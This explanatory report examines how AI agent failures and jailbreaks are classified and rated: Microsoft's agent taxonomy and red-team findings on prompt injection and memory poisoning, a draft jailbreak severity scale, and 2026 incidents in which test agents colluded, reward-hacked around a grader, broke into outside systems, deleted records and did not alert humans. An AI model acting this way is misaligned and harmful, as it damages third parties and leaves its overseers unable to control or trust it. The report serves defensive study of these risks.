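| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent to another goal | Agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | Agent impersonation |
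| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent | XPIA |
| Session context contamination | Information from early in a long session biases the agent's later steps | Memory poisoning |
| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way agents connect to tools, for example with a server that overrides trusted ones | Function compromise |
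| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its system prompt or other internal details | None |

Some of these entries are subdivisions of older ones. The older definition of XPIA covered any data source an agent takes in, which seems to include a screen, although Microsoft considers the visual attack to have "no meaningful precedent" in version 1. A separate entry is still useful for testers, who might otherwise check only emails and documents.

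Supply chain compromise and MCP abuse also overlap. If an agent's owner installs a tool whose description contains malicious instructions, the failure fits both categories. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), which sorts agent security failures into nine classes, explicitly allows such overlaps. Its example is a compromised component that enables an indirect prompt injection, which then gives the attacker more access.

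An attacker could use all seven additions. Microsoft's announcement mentions no change to the 11 safety failures. This may be partly because a red team did the work, and a team that imitates attackers will mostly find attacks. It could test an agent for months without seeing an organisation lose the knowledge it needs to keep its accounts.

Other work from 2026 gives more attention to failures without an attacker. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* includes reward hacking, which was also one of the accidents in the 2019 taxonomy. Cisco also has a category for excessive agency, which it applies to a coding agent that deleted a live database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects real cases similar to several of Microsoft's hypothetical ones, including chatbots that posed as licensed therapists. Microsoft could use cases like these to support the safety half of its list, as it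 used the red team's tests to support the security half.

### What a year of red teaming found

The red team defeated human approval steps more consistently than any other control. XPIA was the most reliable way into a system, and the team often combined it with memory poisoning. One successful injection was enough to affect an agent's later sessions, much as one email had been in the 2025 experiment.

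Microsoft also reports that session context contamination was highly effective and hard to notice. A single misleading remark early in a session may look innocent, and so may each later step it influences. A defender has to examine the whole session to detect the attack, and most of the systems the team tested couldn't do that.

Several tests produced complete zero-click attacks, some of which let the testers steal data or move to other systems. Microsoft's red team uses "zero-click" for attacks that need no human action after someone has started the agent. If MSRC uses the term the same way, that would explain why it could rate EchoLeak Critical even if the victims had to ask Copilot something.

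The findings are hard to use as statistics. Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without saying how many systems the team tested or how often each attack failed. It says the tests disproved some of version 1's predictions but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell which ones to disregard. Red teams also choose which attacks to try, so a high frequency in their reports may partly reflect those choices. Still, the team tested systems in actual use, which makes the findings stronger evidence than a test on an assistant the researchers had built themselves.

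In many of its recommendations, Microsoft treats text with the same suspicion as code. It advises companies to list every plugin, prompt template and tool description an agent uses, keep to known versions, and watch for changes. Each agent should also prove its identity cryptographically instead of just stating its role. These measures fairly directly address risks in the supply chain and in trust between agents. They would do less to protect an agent from a misleading email, because nobody can approve every message in advance.

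### Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability

According to Microsoft, many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the agent worked. The testers often got this information by simply asking the agent. Microsoft describes prompt leaks as "mostly reputational" for simple chatbots but more serious for agents, because they give an attacker details that would otherwise take a lot of probing to find.

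Suppose an AI travel agent has a tool that can send an itinerary to any email address. An attacker who doesn't know about the tool has to guess what to ask for, and every failed attempt gives the owner a chance to notice. If the agent's list of tools leaks, the attacker knows which one to target. In the terms of the 2019 taxonomy, the leak turns a black-box attack into something closer to a white-box one.

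One part of Microsoft tells companies to make disclosure a mandatory part of their tests, but MSRC does not count system prompt extraction, a common form of disclosure, as a vulnerability or pay for reports of it.

The two positions can be reconciled because the red team describes the steps of an attack, while MSRC rates the damage at the end. Knowing an agent's design helps an attacker, but disclosing it does no harm if the agent's defences work, and keeping it secret wouldn't fix a weak defence. Developers of open-source agents publish their prompts and tools, so those agents need defences that still work when everyone knows the design. OWASP similarly argues that operators shouldn't rely on a prompt for security.

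But MSRC's exclusion doesn't distinguish between chatbots and agents, and the red team's argument depends on that distinction. The exclusion's limits are also unclear. The red team's category includes the system prompt, the technical definitions of tools, and the ways to reach an agent's memory. A researcher who extracts only a list of tools can't easily tell whether MSRC would treat it as part of the prompt.

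Because MSRC rates only complete attacks, it avoids many reports about harmless prompts, but it may not learn of a prompt leak until someone finds the flaw that makes the leak useful to an attacker. MSRC could leave prompt leaks unrated but still accept reports about agents that can send data out or change records, and pay a bounty only if the researcher demonstrated harm. The red team would then learn which agents were most useful to attackers.

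### Faults that developers actually report

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from problems that developers had already reported and fixed in 40 open-source projects for AI agents, rather than from what could go wrong. They too found it difficult to decide what counted as an agent project. In the first attempt, two people sorted the projects independently and agreed only modestly better than chance, so the team had to refine its criteria.

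The researchers collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes, using a language model to remove items that weren't about faults. The model agreed with human reviewers in about 85 percent of a sample, so some irrelevant items probably remained. They then drew a random sample of 385, in proportion to the four types of project. The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95 percent confidence:

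n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2

Two of the researchers read the sample in batches of 25, labelled each fault, and gradually grouped the labels into 34 types. The most common root cause, at 28.0 percent, was mismatched data structure, where one part of a system produces something that another can't use. For example, a model might write a date as "next Tuesday" when a booking program expects numbers. Another 21.9 percent came from changes in other software that the agent relied on. These two causes account for about half of the sample, and neither is among Microsoft's 27 failures.

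There is some overlap. Agents that get stuck in endless loops can cause resource exhaustion, and an agent that invents the settings for a tool is hallucinating. But Microsoft describes resource exhaustion as an attack, whereas a programmer who writes the wrong stopping condition can cause a loop that wastes just as much computing.

Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers about their taxonomy. On average, the developers rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8 percent said the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. Some wanted more on coordination between agents, the strongest area of Microsoft's list.

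These figures don't show that Microsoft worried about the wrong things, because they count faults rather than harm, and about 61 percent of the sample came from frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents. Shah and colleagues also looked only at problems that someone had reported and closed. People wouldn't file a bug report with a Python project because an agent gave their colleagues in another country better meeting times, or because of a data theft they hadn't noticed. Still, a company that used only Microsoft's list to plan its tests would miss the faults that its developers are likely to spend much of their time on.

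### Causes, events and impacts

In *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, Politano (2026) objects to the way many companies list AI risks. Politano writes about financial institutions, which keep risk registers to track risks and add up losses. Many of these registers list prompt injection as a risk, but Politano argues that it is only a cause and that the risk is what it leads to, such as an unauthorised payment.

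Politano separates the cause of a failure from the event, which is what the agent does wrong, and the impact, which is the result for the business or its customers. Suppose a customer gets around a weak identity check and persuades an agent to issue a large refund. The weak check is the cause, the fraudulent refund is the event, and the lost money is the impact. An incident can have several causes, but the company must choose one main event so it doesn't count the same loss twice.

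Politano takes the list of causes from OWASP's top ten risks for agents and doesn't direct the objection at Microsoft, although Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* says that its red team helped to shape that list. The criticism also fits Microsoft's taxonomy, which mixes causes, such as XPIA and incorrect permissions, with events, such as dismissing an employee without permission. The taxonomy lists knowledge loss among its eight effects and organizational knowledge loss among its 27 failures. Bryan and colleagues also give agent compromise, another of the failures, as the main impact of a multi-agent jailbreak.

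The email experiment shows how this affects counting. The attack arrived by XPIA, succeeded through memory poisoning, and ended in data theft. Version 2 of Microsoft's taxonomy could also class it as goal hijacking. Someone counting incidents with the taxonomy could therefore enter this one attack under three or more failures, while under Politano's method they would record one event, data exfiltration, with several causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which assigns OWASP's categories to 451 cases, allows several categories per case. Its category totals add up to more than the number of incidents, which is acceptable as long as nobody treats them as shares of a whole.

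Microsoft's list doesn't need to be so tidy for its main purpose. Microsoft calls it "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and wants designers to ask whether each failure could happen in their system. Considering the same danger under two headings takes them only a few extra minutes. Designers also need to know about causes, because causes are often what they can change.

### Why the failures have no severity ratings

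Version 1 has no severity ratings, and Microsoft's announcement of version 2 mentions none. Bryan and colleagues occasionally compare the severity of failures in words. They call cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA) "potentially the most significant failure mode" and expect impersonation to do less damage than agent compromise. But an engineer can't use the taxonomy to decide whether to work first on an agent that manages a calendar with bias or one that might delete a database.

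The omission is surprising given the method. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. An engineer might give the deleted database 9, 2 and 8, and the biased calendar 3, 8 and 6. Both products are 144, although most people would rather have the calendar problem. The scores are therefore a crude guide, but engineers who assign them have to state how bad they think each failure is.

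Bryan and colleagues partly explain this when they write that the impact of a compromised agent depends heavily on the system and its context. Politano's distinction between causes and events helps explain why. A cause has no fixed severity, because the same hidden instruction could change the tone of a summary or empty a mailbox. Events are easier to rate, and MSRC already rates prompt injection by its outcome.

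*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) shows that a list of agent failures can include ratings. It bases them on how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem in time. None of these criteria requires an attacker, so they would apply equally whether an agent deleted a database by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative and unvalidated. Where context matters most, it assumes a typical high-stakes use, so the ratings would probably be lower for an agent that manages a school's lunch menu.

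Microsoft recommends stricter requirements for human approval when an agent's action is harder to reverse or could affect more people and systems. A company that follows this advice has to rank its agent's possible actions by the harm they could cause, whether the agent acts because of an attacker, a misunderstanding or a badly chosen goal.

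## A draft severity scale for jailbreaks

MSRC doesn't rate the severity of jailbreaks, because only the person who typed a jailbreak normally sees its output. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates only jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Microsoft is one of Anthropic's partners on the scale.

### "Low severity" without a scale

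People described jailbreaks as more or less severe before there was an agreed way to measure severity. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* warned that two jailbreaks worked on many companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. One affected eight products and the other seven, and both affected Microsoft's Copilot.

The advisory calls the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", although they could produce instructions for making weapons or code for malware. It adds that the risk was higher because so many products shared the weakness. It doesn't explain what would have made the severity medium or high. The only vendor statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which considered the problem described in the first report a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in its system's architecture.

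### The export controls on Fable 5

A dispute about severity had much larger consequences in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, according to the report, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including those living in the United States.

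The order of 12 June also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was a borderline case involving routine defensive work. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Anthropic tested several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that they could identify and exploit the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also trained a better classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, which the US government's AI testing centre confirmed. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them.

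Part of the difficulty was that "jailbroken" can mean very different things. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, so someone who gets past them may only have obtained help that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Anthropic hopes an agreed scale will let AI developers and governments discuss a jailbreak's risk in consistent terms.

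Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as collaborators on the scale, along with other partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme. The companies do not appear to have said which ideas came from Microsoft or whether it agrees with the whole draft.

### The four axes

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two describe how soon it could cause real-world harm.

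| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker AI models can already do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many different tasks |
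| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that takes a day of skilled prompting but produces an attack as good as a top professional's would rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. One that anybody could copy, but that yields only what a beginner's course teaches, would have the opposite ratings.

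Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 vulnerabilities in a program and only five are real. An attacker who can't tell which five still needs an expert.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (None, or "Informational"), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were four times as serious as the one below, a Critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a Low one.

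Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly a logarithm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

On this reading, a technique that works for twice as many tasks is twice as serious, whatever its other properties. Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", so the formula is a way to understand the draft and not part of it. The formula also helps explain why, under the draft, an assessor who scores the capability gain as zero stops there and records CJS-0. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should have no severity, but a simple sum could still give it a high total for being broad, easy and public.

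Jailbreaks with the same total score can still differ in important ways. For example, one with a point on every axis gives many people a little help. Another, with four points for capability gain and none for anything else, gives expert-level help with a single vulnerability, but only to someone who has obtained a secret technique and can make it work.

### Why judgement can only raise the level

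The calculated level is a minimum. Assessors may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as details of an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
- Someone could combine it with other unfixed problems to do much more damage.

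The first reason covers narrow, expert-level jailbreaks, since one serious discovery alone can justify a higher level. The third reason resembles how MSRC treats chains of flaws in Windows.

The rule also limits a company's ability to argue for a lower rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies contest the severity of jailbreaks even when the report comes from an organisation they know well, such as Gleave's own FAR.AI. But the rule doesn't constrain the scores, which also take judgement. A company that wanted a lower level could score the capability gain as zero, and an outsider who disagreed would have to show that existing tools could not do what the jailbroken model did.

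### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record their activity. It let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. Anthropic uses it in three hypothetical cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw.

The model does the same thing in all three cases. The first two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak is severe because it gives an attacker a way into systems that nobody yet knows how to defend. IT Brief New Zealand summarises Anthropic's view as a "major increase in attacker value". The third is set in the present, when every scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

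Assessors can't use their discretion to lower the level, but it can still fall over time. They can score the jailbreak again when better tools become available, and the new calculation gives a new minimum.

Measuring the extra help is sensible, since blocking a model from doing what any scanner does mostly inconveniences defenders. The drawback is that if a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model become less severe without anybody having fixed anything, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. Gradual progress could have the same effect. If each new model is only slightly better at hacking than the tools already available, every jailbreak might have a small capability gain, even though attackers would be far more capable after ten such models than at the start.

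It is also unclear whether the existing tools include other models that an attacker has to jailbreak first. This matters for cases like the one in the CERT Coordination Center's advisory, where the same wording worked on several companies' products. If other jailbroken models count, each company could argue that its own model adds nothing, because the attacker could get the same answer from the others. The advisory treats the number of vulnerable products as a reason for more concern, but none of the four axes measures it, since breadth refers to the attacker's tasks and targets.

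The Log4Shell reasoning strongly favours Anthropic when applied to the jailbreak behind the export controls. If much weaker models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, the jailbreak added little or no capability and might have been rated "Informational", even though it led to the model going offline worldwide. Anthropic proposed this criterion immediately after a dispute in which it had relied on the same argument, though that doesn't make the criterion wrong.

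### How the scale differs from MSRC's ratings

| | MSRC's AI severity classification | Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Usually another user of the product | Anyone the attacker might go on to attack |
| Baseline | The access the attacker already has | The tools attackers already have |
| Can the rating fall because other tools improve? | No | Yes |
| Role of likelihood | Small: MSRC also considers ease of exploitation | Large: two of the four axes |
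| Use of discretion | Microsoft may depart from its table in either direction | Assessors may only raise the level |

Suppose someone jailbreaks Copilot and gets a working method for breaking into a hospital's network. The jailbreak itself exposes no Copilot user's data or account, so MSRC's rules treat Copilot's answer as a content-related issue, but it could reach the top level of the CJS scale. MSRC rated EchoLeak Critical, but capability gain measures what an attacker learns about hacking, and stealing a worker's data through EchoLeak teaches the attacker nothing about it. A company that wanted to rate both cases would need both systems.

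Because the two baselines differ, time also affects the ratings differently. If Copilot exposes one customer's email to another, the harm is just as great when fifty other products have the same flaw, but the advantage an attacker gains from a piece of knowledge depends on who else has it. MSRC uses a similar idea elsewhere, since public availability is one of its tests for whether harmful content is in scope.

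For ordinary software, Microsoft rates severity separately from the chance of an attack, which it estimates in another index. Anthropic combines the two, so secrecy directly affects the severity level. A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is published. This is a reasonable estimate of immediate danger, but it also lets a company lower a jailbreak's severity rating by persuading its finder to stay quiet, for example through the non-disclosure agreement in a bounty programme.

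Like Microsoft, Anthropic excludes techniques that reveal system prompts from its scheme, and it publishes its own prompts anyway. Its classifiers for cyberattacks also don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. The scale is therefore much narrower than Microsoft's list of harmful-content categories. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent would have no severity rating under either company's scheme.

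### Criticism and a second proposal

Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid start but worries that people will misuse the resulting rating, as they have misused CVSS. Many organisations decided what to patch first from the CVSS base score alone, which does not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the system it affects. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach for federal agencies with a decision procedure called SSVC. A method that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit in the next 30 days can reportedly give the same protection with an eighth of the work.

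The newsletter's main objection is that the scale leaves out what the jailbroken system can do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that controls a company's live servers pose very different dangers, even if the same jailbreak works on both. The company running the agent therefore has good reason to make its own assessment. The omission matters less for the risk the scale is meant to measure, because someone who wants help with an attack can copy the chatbot's answer and use it elsewhere.

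Another concern is who should control the scale, since some of the companies drafting it make models that it would grade. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body, ideally OWASP, which is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for flaws in AI systems, including data poisoning and misaligned agents. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the AIVSS project and so has an interest in it. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google also have representatives among the founders, which would make it easier to combine the two efforts but means that moving the scale to OWASP wouldn't remove the companies' influence.

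There is a stronger case for having some severity scale than for adopting this one. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. Companies that can't eliminate jailbreaks need some way to decide which to deal with first, and the proof doesn't show how dangerous the remaining ones are or how hard they are to find.

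The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, followed with a second proposal in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the proposal, a rating system modelled on CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Anthropic and Microsoft are both members of the Forum, so its system may have developed from the earlier draft.

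Microsoft does not appear to have adopted either system for its own products.

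## AI failures that have no attacker

MSRC's ratings and the draft jailbreak scale are both designed for cases where somebody is trying to misuse the system. The 2019 taxonomy also covered systems that fail without an attacker. Two of these accidental failures were reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, and side effects, where it does damage while pursuing its goal. Microsoft left both out of the 2019 bug bar supplement and the 2023 AI severity classification.

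Two failures from the 2019 work partly returned in April 2025 under other names. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the agent taxonomy as a continuation of that work, but none of the 27 agent failures has either of the old names. Side effects are the easier of the two to trace. For example, an agent may delete existing records to make room for new ones, which the taxonomy lists as a prioritisation failure. Some side effects also count as "excessive agency", which the taxonomy classes as a security failure even when nobody attacks the agent. Bryan and colleagues list misalignment and impact outside the intended environment as effects, and note that both can occur without an attack.

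Reward hacking has no clear successor. The nearest entry is goal hijacking, from version 2, but Microsoft reserves that term for cases where adversarial instructions redirect an agent. It doesn't cover agents that start cheating without such instructions, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did about five weeks after Microsoft announced version 2.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’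 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that nobody could break into 30 to 40 percent of the programs through the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they had read the paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this grader. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, and 97 showed an interest in the grader. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

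The figures are approximate because the investigators used other AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and those agents made mistakes.

Anthropic found four cases involving its own Claude models during similar exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a third party's system but stopped when it recognised the system was real. The fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

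These agents were attackers from the victims' point of view, but nobody had told the agents to attack those victims, and no outsider had manipulated the models. A security team at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore not have found a person responsible.

### What Microsoft's schemes would call the break-ins

| Scheme | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models | Severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 taxonomy | Reward hacking | Side effects; arguably distributional shift, since much of their training took place in simulations | None |
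| AI severity classification | No category, unless messages between agents count as prompt injection | No category | None, or possibly Critical for prompt injection |
| Agent taxonomy | Excessive agency, insufficient isolation | The same, plus misinterpretation of instructions for the model that attacked the wrong company | None |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. The message fits Microsoft's definition of indirect prompt injection, but it came from another of OpenAI's own agents. Many other agents joined without any persuasion, so calling the message the flaw would miss most of the problem.

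The same episode shows a limit of Microsoft's advice that agents should prove their identity cryptographically. After one of the OpenAI agents accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them set this up for themselves, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature can confirm who sent an instruction, but not whether anyone should follow it. In this case, signing helped the agents cooperate on something they weren't supposed to be doing.

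### Who would report the problem, and how bad it was

MSRC's process starts when somebody reports a flaw. The OpenAI agents had information about the attack before anyone else. Many wrote that it was outside their task, but METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was.

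An outside researcher could hardly have helped, because only the companies had the transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three Claude cases on 30 July, after Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic missed the fourth case in that review and found it in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

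MSRC would also have struggled to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the attack, so even METR's investigators couldn't run it.

Rating the behaviour is harder still. Microsoft rates vulnerabilities by their worst theoretical outcome, which works for a bug in a photo viewer because the bug gives access to a fixed set of things. But the worst outcome of an agent's tendency to ignore its limits depends on what the agent can access. Almost any such tendency in a capable agent would therefore be Critical, and engineers could not use the ratings to decide which to fix first.

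In an assessment it calls subjective, Anthropic instead rated the three cases it had studied in depth by how worrying the model's reasoning was, on a colour scale from green to red. Mythos 5 got red for disregarding strong evidence that it was on the real internet. The model that deleted a real company's records got only green and yellow, partly because it had recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target. MSRC would probably have considered the deleted records at least as serious as the malicious package. Anthropic was trying to judge what a model might do next time, so it had reason to put less weight on the damage already done.

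### Patches and retraining

The ordinary system suited part of the OpenAI incident well. The agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for developers. OpenAI reported the flaws to the vendor, JFrog, whose *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes how it fixed them for all its customers.

JFrog's *Security Advisories* lists three Artifactory flaws from 27 July that appear to be among them, two rated High and one Medium. The Medium flaw let Artifactory send requests to any outside address, which is how OpenAI says its agents first reached the internet. Microsoft might have left this route open if it had rated the flaw Moderate, unless staff had considered what an attacker could combine the flaw with.

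Nobody could patch the agents' behaviour in the same way. OpenAI's response includes stronger isolation, more monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, and training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is broken. Anthropic also trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure.

Anthropic tested the results in a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. That is a large improvement, but a software engineer would not consider a flaw fixed if it still occurred that often. The newer models always wrote that the setting was simulated before doing anything harmful, so the test may overstate how often they would do harm on the real internet.

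Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four cases, as the company believes, but it can't prevent every failure of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Harm spread over many people

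The agent taxonomy also includes failures that are harder to notice than the break-ins because they hurt many people slightly. It gives the example of a calendar agent that favours colleagues in the United States. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees elsewhere, and the agent gives each of them one extra evening meeting a fortnight. Together they lose 78,000 evenings a year, but each person sees only an occasional late meeting, which could easily have an innocent explanation.

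An employee who suspected bias could report it to MSRC as "AI derived harm", but the report would get no severity rating, and one person's calendar would be weak evidence. The company that runs the agent can find the problem much more easily, because it can compare how many meetings fall outside working hours in each office.

The company would then have to decide what counts as fair. If eight people on a team work in Seattle and two in Delhi, always meeting during Seattle's working day inconveniences the fewest people, but the same two every time. Taking turns would be fairer to those two but would inconvenience more people overall. An engineer can't fix the agent until somebody has chosen between these rules.

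Emotional dependence, which the taxonomy calls a parasocial relationship, is even harder to report. Someone might talk to an assistant every night for a year and gradually stop seeing friends. Every reply may be kind and sensible, leaving no bad answer to screenshot. The evidence is a year of private conversations that the user may not want anyone to read, and the user may not agree that anything is wrong. A fix could also do harm, since a sudden change in the assistant might distress the people who depend on it most.

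The AI severity classification doesn't measure how many people a failure affects. This makes sense for a data theft that an attacker can repeat against anyone, but it also means that thousands of small harms can't add up to a high severity rating.

### Objections to rating one flaw at a time

A single transcript can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. In one case, Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same case, it usually continued the attack, so a rating based on the original transcript would have reflected an unusually good outcome.

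Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to break out, and each attempt is independent, a test of *n* agents will catch it at least once with this probability:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The chance is about 1 percent for 100 agents and about 86 percent for 20,000, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Real agents may also influence each other. One of OpenAI's agents set up the main message board, and within hours more than 50 others were using it.

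The danger also depends on where a company uses the model. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's software and system prompt. A single severity rating for the model would therefore be badly wrong in one setting or the other. Microsoft already lowers a Windows rating when a flaw requires an unusual configuration, and it could similarly rate a model separately for each product, although somebody would have to repeat the tests whenever the product changed.

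A third difficulty is that the cause may lie in training, long before the failure appears. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the training then reinforced it. Anthropic tested its models in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight ordinary models attacked, but one it had trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. One fault in training can therefore produce many different bad actions. If a security team gives each action its own case number, it may block them one by one without fixing the cause.

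The cause can also look harmless at the time. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of the impossible tasks and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. A high severity rating would have been hard to justify for such a small difference in scores.

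METR did not investigate how training had produced the OpenAI agents' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and trace the worst ones to their origins in training. This work would complement a bug bar. A company still needs to fix the vulnerability an agent escaped through, and it can do so long before it understands why the agent was looking for a way out.

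### Scoring risk from recorded incidents

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring system that doesn't depend on an attacker. The researchers studied more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents and sorted the failures into 29 groups, with more than 120 narrower types. They argue that engineers can't use existing frameworks to judge whether a chatbot's invented facts are more dangerous than a recommendation system's declining accuracy.

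CORTEX builds a score in five stages:

1. Multiply a failure's likelihood by its impact, using an exponential function that gives extra weight to the most serious risks.
2. Adjust for the context and for governance, meaning the laws and standards that apply.
3. Adjust for technical exposure, such as how easily the system's performance drifts or an attacker can manipulate it.
4. Adjust for the place where the system operates and for the risk that remains after safeguards.
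5. Estimate the uncertainty, partly by Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the score many times with randomly varied inputs.

The result is a score with a range around it. A hospital and a film website could get different scores for the same failure, and so could one system before and after retraining. Letting scores vary in this way answers two of the objections to a fixed rating for each flaw.

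The approach is weaker on the failures discussed here. About 1,200 incidents across 120 types average only about ten per type, and some types must have far fewer. A count of incidents also doesn't give a failure's likelihood unless somebody knows how often people used the systems without trouble. Simulation can show how much a score varies when the inputs change, but it can't supply incidents that nobody recorded. The calendar agent's victims would probably never appear in a database, and hundreds of agents planning an attack together had little precedent.

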